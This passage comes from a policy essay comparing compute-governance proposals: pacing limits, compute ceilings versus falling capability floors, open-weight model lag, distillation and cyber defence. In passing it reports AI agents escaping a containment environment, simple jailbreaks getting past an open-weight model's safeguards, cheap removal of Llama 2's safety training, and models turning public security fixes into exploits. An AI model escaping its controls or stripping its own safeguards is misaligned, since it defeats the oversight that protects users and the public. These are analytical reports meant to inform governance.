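| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet | Everything | None yet | No |
| Sanders and Casar | No superintelligence, and a temporary pause | Less capable AI, after the pause | Prison, corporate death penalty | No |
| Larsen and Dean | 15% of compute for capabilities research | Serving customers, safety research | Audited logs | Yes |
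| Amodei | A 60–90 day wait, and power to block dangerous models | Development that passes the tests | Evaluators, government agency | No |

Even proposals that do not limit compute may need information about it. A company could obey a waiting period on the chips that auditors can see and break it on hidden ones. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute.

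### What a six-week delay achieves

Acting alone, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next, and it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much.

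The AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms and data in the meantime, and the January run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities are postponed.

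A waiting period slows AI research with each new model. Lifland expects that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates that the first would be delayed by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

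Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his waiting period would not provide that much time. Larsen and Dean's cap would come closer, with a delay of about a year if it began in January 2027. These figures all come from one group's model or rough estimates, and members of that group favour compute caps, so the agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than it looks. But whether or not the model is right, delaying one large run does little if everything that feeds into the next run continues.

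### The argument from accidents

The accident argument is that developers may build a system they cannot control before anyone has worked out how to make it safe. MIRI's researchers reason that training produces billions of numerical weights that nobody can read well enough to check a model's goals, and that nobody can predict how capable a larger model will be. If the first uncontrollable model is also capable of disempowering humanity, developers will have no chance to learn from the mistake, so they need to stop some way short of building it.

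OpenAI's July incident supports part of this argument. Its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, and for a trivial reason. The incident is much weaker evidence that the amount of training compute caused the escape, or that the next failure will be irreversible.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make powerful AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and in his November essay he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years. If Amodei is right, a halt lasting decades would needlessly give up medical and economic benefits. On Lifland's view, a halt of a few months would be useful mainly for negotiating a longer one.

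Having AI systems do the safety research might make a long halt unnecessary. MIRI replies that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough may not be trustworthy.

People who accept the accident argument also disagree about when to slow down. A regulator could wait until a particular model looks dangerous and then demand proof that it is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak arguments. A compute limit requires no such judgement, but it also stops large models that would have been harmless.

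### The argument from competition

The structural argument does not depend on how hard it is to control AI. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each rank the possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst: racing while the other slows down, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow down together.

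A shared limit solves this problem if a developer would lose more by breaking it than it could gain by racing alone. Inspections are essential because nobody can punish an undetected violation. If the developers fear falling behind more than they want to win, inspections might be enough without any penalty, since each would hold back once it could see the other holding back.

This is the kind of collective remedy that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, but it needs wide membership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. An American law alone could ease the competitive pressure between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not between the United States and China.

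Amodei thinks that competition can also encourage safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This seems plausible for publishing safety research or admitting outside evaluators, but less so for slowing down, because a company that copies a long delay falls behind those that don't.

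The structural argument does little to determine where the limit should be. A shared ceiling would stop rivals from outdoing each other above it whether it were set at 10^24 or 10^28 operations. The accident argument requires a ceiling low enough to exclude uncontrollable models, and it would apply even with only one developer. People can therefore support a shared limit for both reasons and still disagree by several orders of magnitude about what it should be.

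### Misuse of existing models

Limits on training do not take models away from people who already have them. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a criminal group with eight H100s could still run Llama 3.1 405B, because eight is half the number of chips that would require monitoring. The group could also train the model on about four billion more tokens without approval, far more than it would need to remove the safeguards.

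A ceiling would do more to reduce future misuse. If it prevented stronger models, nobody could publish, steal or abuse them, and defenders would have more time to prepare for the abilities attackers already have. MIRI's researchers count this as a benefit of a halt, although misuse is not their main reason for wanting one.

Sanders and Casar go somewhat further with existing systems. Their agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal could work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. Larsen and Dean's cap could even increase the use of current models, since it would push compute towards serving customers. In their example, the share spent on detecting misuse also rises, from 4% to 11%, but they do not require companies to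 do this.

### Research, outsiders and power

Under a compute ceiling, researchers could still use smaller experiments to find better methods, which could eventually produce dangerous models below the ceiling. MIRI's treaty would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence, while trying to spare narrow applications. MIRI admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but thinks enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the research and cannot be interviewed in the same way.

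Larsen and Dean would cap research compute without banning any ideas, but someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and safety work often improves capabilities too. Larsen and Dean acknowledge on the proposal's website that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

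Another objection is that whoever stays out of an agreement will gain from it. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Supporters of a treaty reply that the United States and China together could deny chips to almost everyone else. This is credible as long as so few companies make chips, but it requires China to join.

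*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing. This would probably reduce China's gain without eliminating it, since a follower that can make its own discoveries as well as copy will eventually overtake a leader that stands still. Lifland would pause anyway to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht considers a pause a blunder because the United States might have to resume in a worse position than before.

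The institutions that enforce a limit would also have a great deal of power. MIRI's treaty begins with a council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A French university that wanted to train a model on 100 H100s for a week would need permission from both governments' inspectors and would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. Either government could use that power to hold back a commercial rival or protect its own companies. Belfield's joint project would also concentrate power, by giving one group of allies control of frontier training.

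MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse monitoring of chips and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, and argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence, with very little public oversight. That argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks its owners could control it. To everyone else, the treaty would look like a powerful international authority created to prevent a danger that might be distant or take another form.

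## Limits on the largest training runs versus control of cheap dangerous capabilities

Frontier ceilings limit the largest training runs. Controls meant to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as writing working cyberattacks, away from people who would abuse it have to cover compute use down to the capability floor, the smallest amount of compute needed to obtain that capability. The largest runs keep growing while the floor for any given capability keeps falling, so the two kinds of control apply to increasingly different amounts of compute.

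### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described both movements with one simple model. A developer's money buys operations, and the operations produce a model with a certain performance:

operations = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(operations)

f_h is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and f_a is how well the training methods turn computing into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

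A given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. As a result, the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first.

As training methods improve, a leading developer, a small company and an individual can each train more capable models on a constant budget. The leading developer reaches a given dangerous capability first, then the small company, and eventually the individual. By then the leading developer may have found something more dangerous. The capability spreads even if the leading developer never publishes anything. It may also appear without much warning, because particular abilities can emerge abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly.

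The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people use only AI systems they have trained themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. Leading developers raise their spending faster than others and keep many discoveries secret, which slows the spread of capabilities. But if someone publishes or steals a system's weights, other people can use it without training their own.

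### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that some dangerous capability takes a training run of 10^26 operations today, which is also the size of the largest run. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, the same capability will need 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, in four years. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they will reach 10^26 × 4^4, or about 2.6 × 10^28 operations, in the same period. A legal threshold that stayed at 10^26 would then be about 80 times too high to cover a run that produces the capability, while the largest runs would be about 260 times the threshold.

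Recent estimates suggest that the two will separate faster than this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

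| Yearly efficiency gain and frontier growth | Compute for the same capability after four years | Largest run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 3× and 4× | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Low estimate: 2× and 5× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| Best guess: 10× and 5× | 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
| High estimate: 50× and 5× | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^28 |

The best guess makes the largest run about 2.4 times bigger than in the illustration, but the floor more than 100 times lower. Eight H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks at their 16-bit peak. A single H100 could perform the number of operations in the last row in under five hours. That is hard to believe, and a rate as high as the one in that row is unlikely to last four years.

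The cost of reaching a given capability falls even faster than the compute required, because Epoch AI also found that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and rental prices fall in line with chip prices, the same capability would cost about $175,000 four years later with a threefold yearly efficiency gain, and about $1,400 with a tenfold one.

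The frontier is much easier to predict than the floor. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the frontier's yearly growth is four- to sixfold, so after four years the high end is about five times the low end. The low and high estimates for the floor differ by a factor of almost 400,000. Even the frontier trend could be out of date, since the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have disclosed less.

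### Why estimates of the floor differ so much

Researchers usually estimate efficiency gains by finding newer models that match an older model's test scores with less training compute. They have few models to compare, often have to guess the compute, and can't tell how far a developer has tuned a model to the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the method is sensitive enough for careless use to produce an estimated gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in one year. Most studies also leave out much of the progress in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

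MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* probably gives the highest serious estimate, with the compute needed to reach a given capability halving every two months. The estimate tracks whichever model has reached that capability with the least compute so far. This is a sensible measure for misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous capability doesn't care whether the savings come from new ideas or from copying.

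*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to think the floor falls more slowly. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If most measured progress comes from a few innovations like this, which work better at larger scales, developers with small budgets benefit much less than the leaders do.

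By this account the gain at 10^23 operations is only about 2.2-fold a year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so that figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. They also did not measure the effect of better training data, which may explain much of recent progress. Small developers can use better data too, if they can get it.

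### The largest run, the floor and relative shares

The relevant quantity differs for each category of risk. For accidents, it is the size of the largest training run, because the developer who spends the most is the most likely to produce a model with abilities nobody has seen before, and the first who could lose control of one. For misuse, it is the minimum cost of a capability already known to be dangerous, because that determines how many people can obtain it. For structural risk, it is each company's or state's share of compute, because they feel pressure from what their rivals have, whatever the absolute amounts.

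A threshold meant to cover only the few largest developers would have to rise about fivefold a year, while one meant to keep covering a particular capability would have to fall, at a best guess, about tenfold a year. At those rates, two thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of 50 after one year.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations does not measure relative shares of compute. Suppose one developer's largest run uses 10^26 operations, its rival's uses 10^25, and both grow fourfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 initially separates the two. Two years later both runs exceed it, at 1.6 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations, although the leader's is still ten times larger and the pressure on each developer may not have changed.

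Companies' actual shares of computing power also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years. A company can increase its share without crossing a fixed threshold, for example by running more copies of its models instead of starting a larger training run.

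A government could set a high compute threshold for frontier models and a separate low one for dangerous capabilities, but the low one would be harder to maintain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with efficiency improving threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, most of them doing harmless work. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

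The risks also correspond only approximately to the quantities. Accidents can involve systems far below the frontier, as the Uber crash did. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leading developers recognised that a model was uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, falling costs would let more and more others build one. A limit on the largest training run would then fail to prevent the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

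Misuse can also begin at the frontier. A state with its own leading developer could misuse new capabilities before they become cheap. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it feared how malicious customers might use the newest capabilities.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide the best recent evidence on how fast capabilities spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the gap in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

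| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2025 models | Cyber capability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 models | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
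| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, so the shortest lag estimates probably overstate what these models can do. Even so, all the estimates are under a year, which is less than the eighteen months the US government took to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.

These lags also show that the floor does not always fall smoothly. Better training methods lower it gradually, but publishing a model lowers it at once from the cost of training the model to the cost of running it. AISI simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically got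 about a third of the way before it stalled, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so this was well short of a real attack. But running costs are also falling, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given test score drops five- to tenfold a year.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to the frontier. In August 2026 the company said it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners early access in the meantime.

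Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but weak safeguards matter less than usual in an open-weight model because users can remove them.

### Distillation and small specialised models

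Z.ai did this with far less compute than its American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

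Distillation can be very cheap. By Epoch AI's account, about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into a smaller one. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

Eight H100s could do that in little more than a day at their peak 16-bit speed. This excludes the compute needed to train the smaller model in the first place, but developers can start from an existing open-weight model.

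Much of a model's ability survives distillation if the smaller model is not too small. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The reduction can be much larger for someone who wants only a narrow capability.

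A company that wants to compete with OpenAI needs a model that is good at nearly everything, but a criminal group may need one that is good at only one kind of attack. Developers can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models private or releasing them only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Once a widely available model has a dangerous capability, developers can do little to stop others from distilling it.

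Specialised biological tools may need little training compute even when first developed. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10^20 operations to train, or little more than a day on one H100. This evidence is from 2023 or earlier, and predicting a protein's structure is far from making a biological weapon. But if such a tool did become dangerous, it would need too little compute for a compute threshold to catch it.

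*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argued that compute governance relies on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous models are large, expensive and easy to find, and expected small, hidden and open-weight models to undermine it. The cyber evidence only partly supports this. GLM-5.3 came from a well-known company with large clusters, and a government could have identified it before its release. The model became hard to control when Z.ai published the weights.

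### Using the delay to build defences

If leading developers discover dangerous capabilities first, they can use them to help everyone else prepare. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. During this time, the leading developers have better models and more chips to run them on, so they can look for weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz suggest that governments might sometimes "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

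This has already been tested in software security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

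But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users have installed the fix. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users, and a skilled reader can use them to work out what was wrong with the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these public changes and asked it to attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against six recent releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read any file on a user's computer and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to load a malicious web page.

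According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiments, the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack. All six attacks relied on one further vulnerability, which Mozilla has since fixed. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. Attackers do not always succeed, but a defender who is slow to deliver fixes can lose the benefit of having found the problem first.

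Publishing fixes faster than users receive them can help attackers, because each public fix gives them clues to a vulnerability that users still have until the update arrives. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and, without source code, from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

A defensive lead is therefore useful only if defenders can find a weakness, fix it and get the fix installed before the capability spreads. A lag of four to seven months may be enough for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it is much less likely to be enough for a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

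Advocates of open models reply that small organisations also need good models to protect themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's security incident in July. This is a fair point, but it supports giving defenders access more than giving everyone access at the same time.

Where attack is much easier than defence, even a long lead may not help. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model. A much stronger model might be unable to find a cure, and any cure would still have to be tested, manufactured and delivered to patients. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers however much compute they had.

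The lead also shrinks if better models stop being noticeably better at a given capability, although the leaders can still run more copies. Some defences would be too intrusive to use, such as reading everyone's private messages to detect AI manipulation. Relying on the strongest models for defence also adds a new danger if those models are hard to control.

By June 2026, some governments seemed to have given up on keeping cyber capabilities from spreading. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries) as accepting that these capabilities could no longer be limited to benign actors.

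### How a frontier ceiling would affect the floor

A cap on the largest training runs would probably slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability. Frontier models would be weaker, so other developers would have less to distil, and the models would be less help in finding more efficient training methods, a connection Kembery calls a "slipstream effect". If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that much of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency depends on larger runs, a cap would reduce that progress as well.

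But a ceiling would also reduce the lead that defenders rely on. In the earlier example, if a ceiling held the leader at 10^26 operations while the rival's largest run kept growing fourfold a year from 10^25, the rival would catch up in about 20 months. Pilz and colleagues similarly think pauses work best while few actors have the dangerous capability, because a long pause gives others time to develop it.

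How much it matters if defenders lose their lead depends on the capability. A few months' lead allowed them to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, so losing it could be harmful. A lead helps little against a biological agent with no practical cure, so keeping that capability out of reach for longer would help more.

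## What the cases share and whether the three categories imply different responses

The six cases differ greatly in coverage, trigger, consequence and membership. The stated aims in the table come from officials or other supporters. The last column is a judgement about which harms would become less likely if everyone obeyed the rule as written. It lists American advantage separately from structural risk because strengthening one competitor does not necessarily ease the competition.

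| Case | Covers | Trigger | What follows | Who else must take part | Stated aims | What the design mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls on China | Exporters selling to Chinese companies | Performance of each chip | Refusal or case-by-case review | Countries that make chipmaking equipment or could divert chips | Misuse, accidents, structural risk | American advantage, with some limits on misuse by the Chinese state |
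| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Chip buyers almost everywhere, owners of closed models | Chips per company or country, 10^26 operations for models | Licence, cap or refusal | Middle-group governments, in the long run | Misuse, structural risk | American advantage, with some protection against theft by states |
| Training-compute thresholds | Developers of large models | 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Reports, tests, sometimes audits | Nobody, within one market | Misuse, accidents | Accidents and misuse of frontier models |
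| Cloud customer checks | Cloud providers and their customers | Anything from one small account to near-frontier use | Identity check, report or licence | Other countries with clouds, unless their chips depend on American technology | Misuse, accidents, American advantage | Depends on the version |
| Hardware verification | Owners of advanced chips | Possession of a chip, or a large training run | Evidence, or in some designs a block | Chip designers, and rival states if it supports a treaty | All three | Whatever rule it supports |
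| Limits on frontier training | Leading developers | 10^24 to 10^26 operations, a share of compute, or a new model | Ban, approval or delay | Every country with a leading developer | Accidents, structural risk | Accidents and structural risk |

The gap between aims and design is widest for accidents. Every case except the Diffusion Rule has supporters who cite accidents, but only the threshold laws and some of the proposed limits would make a developer address the safety of its models.

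### Compute as a common cause

Perhaps people with different worries all propose governing chips because every kind of harm depends on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that the misuse and accident perspectives focus on the last step before a harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. Chips are needed much earlier. A single training run can produce a model that would help a terrorist and might also escape its developer's control, so preventing the run would prevent both. Sastry and colleagues likewise describe compute governance as working upstream of the risks, but they add that it is also upstream of the benefits, which makes it a blunt tool.

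Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. Inspectors who track enriched uranium guard against both terrorists and states that want nuclear weapons, without needing to know which of them would have used it. The paper partly credits this system for the absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. But the comparison fails once a model exists, because a bomb's design still requires uranium to be of use, while anyone who downloads a model's weights no longer needs the compute that trained it.

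Reducing compute often does not reduce misuse, so compute is not a common cause of every kind of harm in the full sense. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. They also note that the image generator Stable Diffusion could already run, slowly, on a phone. A government therefore could not realistically control the compute needed to make a deepfake, which was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of misuse.

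It can also fail for structural risk, because competitive pressure depends on relative shares of compute. If a developer with 200,000 chips and a rival with 100,000 both lose half, the ratio is still two to one. If only the rival loses half, the ratio becomes four to one, which might make the leader relax or the rival panic.

AI's dependence on an input is also not enough to make controlling that input a popular remedy. AI depends on electricity and skilled engineers too, but few people propose rationing electricity to prevent AI disasters. The common dependence on compute explains most about the creation of frontier models, where compute is both necessary and unusually easy to control.

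### Several instruments under one name

Compute governance may be a group of different remedies rather than a single one, just as taxes, fines and subsidies are different remedies that all work through money. Sastry and colleagues list twelve mechanisms, including a chip registry, support for beneficial AI projects, a change in the overall pace of AI progress, and physical limits on how chips connect. Some of these work in opposite directions. For example, a government is allocating compute both when it gives chips to university laboratories and when it refuses them to a foreign company.

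Even the same trigger can lead to different remedies. A model trained with 10^26 operations could need an export licence under the Diffusion Rule, a published safety framework in California, or a regulator's prior approval under Belfield's proposal.

A single instrument that worked well against all three kinds of risk at one setting would be the best evidence against this explanation. A very low ceiling such as MIRI's comes closest, although malicious users would keep the models they already have. The threshold laws cover two of the three categories.

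The several instruments do not match the categories one to one. How each should be set depends more on who might cause the harm and how much compute they would need. A criminal group and a hostile state both pose misuse risks, but a rule aimed at the group has to cover an account with eight chips, which a rule aimed at the state can usually ignore. The risk that a developer loses control of its model and the risk that criminals steal it belong to different categories, but a regulator can ask one company about both dangers on the same form.

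### Agreement without a shared reason

People can also support the same rule while wanting different things from it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it but not on any deeper principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law protecting endangered species, which some people support because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that such agreements help keep societies stable and let people show each other respect.

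The chip controls on China fit this description well. Even officials in the administration that introduced them gave different reasons. Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told The Wire China that the controls were necessary because AI would drive future military operations.

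Outside government the reasons vary even more. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post by a supporter, divides the controls' other defenders into safety researchers, who care about existential risk, and China hawks and protectionists, who want to defend American security and business. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) described rival alliances for and against the controls that crossed party lines. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, pressed President Trump on the controls as he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Less than three months later the Republican Tim Scott endorsed the bills in Congress. Anthropic's chief executive has defended the controls as a way to gain time for safety research. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company left a major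 trade association in September 2026 in a dispute over chips and national security.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended this kind of agreement for AI policy, between researchers worried about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. They thought it suited problems that needed urgent action when the underlying disagreement was unlikely to end soon. One of their precedents was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. By keeping to concrete policy goals, these scientists helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

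Stix and Maas also warned that such agreements were a stopgap and could be brittle, and that people might agree on vague principles without settling what anyone should do. The bill to ban Blackwell sales to China is concrete enough to avoid the last problem, but general support for "compute governance" is not.

Their warning about brittleness suggests a test. If supporters have different reasons, changing the rule should divide them according to what they fear. If they stay together through every change, they probably share a deeper reason. Supporters have already divided over remote access to chips. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the United States could refuse to sell China any chips but allow Chinese companies broad, monitored access to cloud computing. This might satisfy someone who mainly wants to be able to stop a dangerous training run, but not Scott, who objected to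 Chinese developers using American chips remotely. In November the Bureau restricted large rentals.

Some supporters do, however, share the premise that dramatic AI breakthroughs will come very soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), drawing on dozens of interviews, found that advocates of tight control often expected this, while many who favoured exporting widely expected a gradual process lasting decades. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) made the same connection, arguing for looser controls because AI progress had plateaued. AI advanced so much during the rest of the year that this argument no longer holds, but it shows how much of the dispute was about how fast AI would progress. Estevez's military argument doesn't depend on that forecast, since AI much weaker than superintelligence can be useful in war.

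This kind of agreement also helps explain the mismatch between aims and designs in the table, because supporters who agree only on an outcome have no guarantee that the text will reflect all their reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general turned into a policy of slowing China down.

### Objections to the three categories

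The analysis above assumes that misuse, accidents and structural risk are worth distinguishing. The AI researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that separating accidents from misuse is harmful. Krueger objects that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the disaster, when the developers probably knew of the risk and did not take it seriously enough, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, and regards most existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

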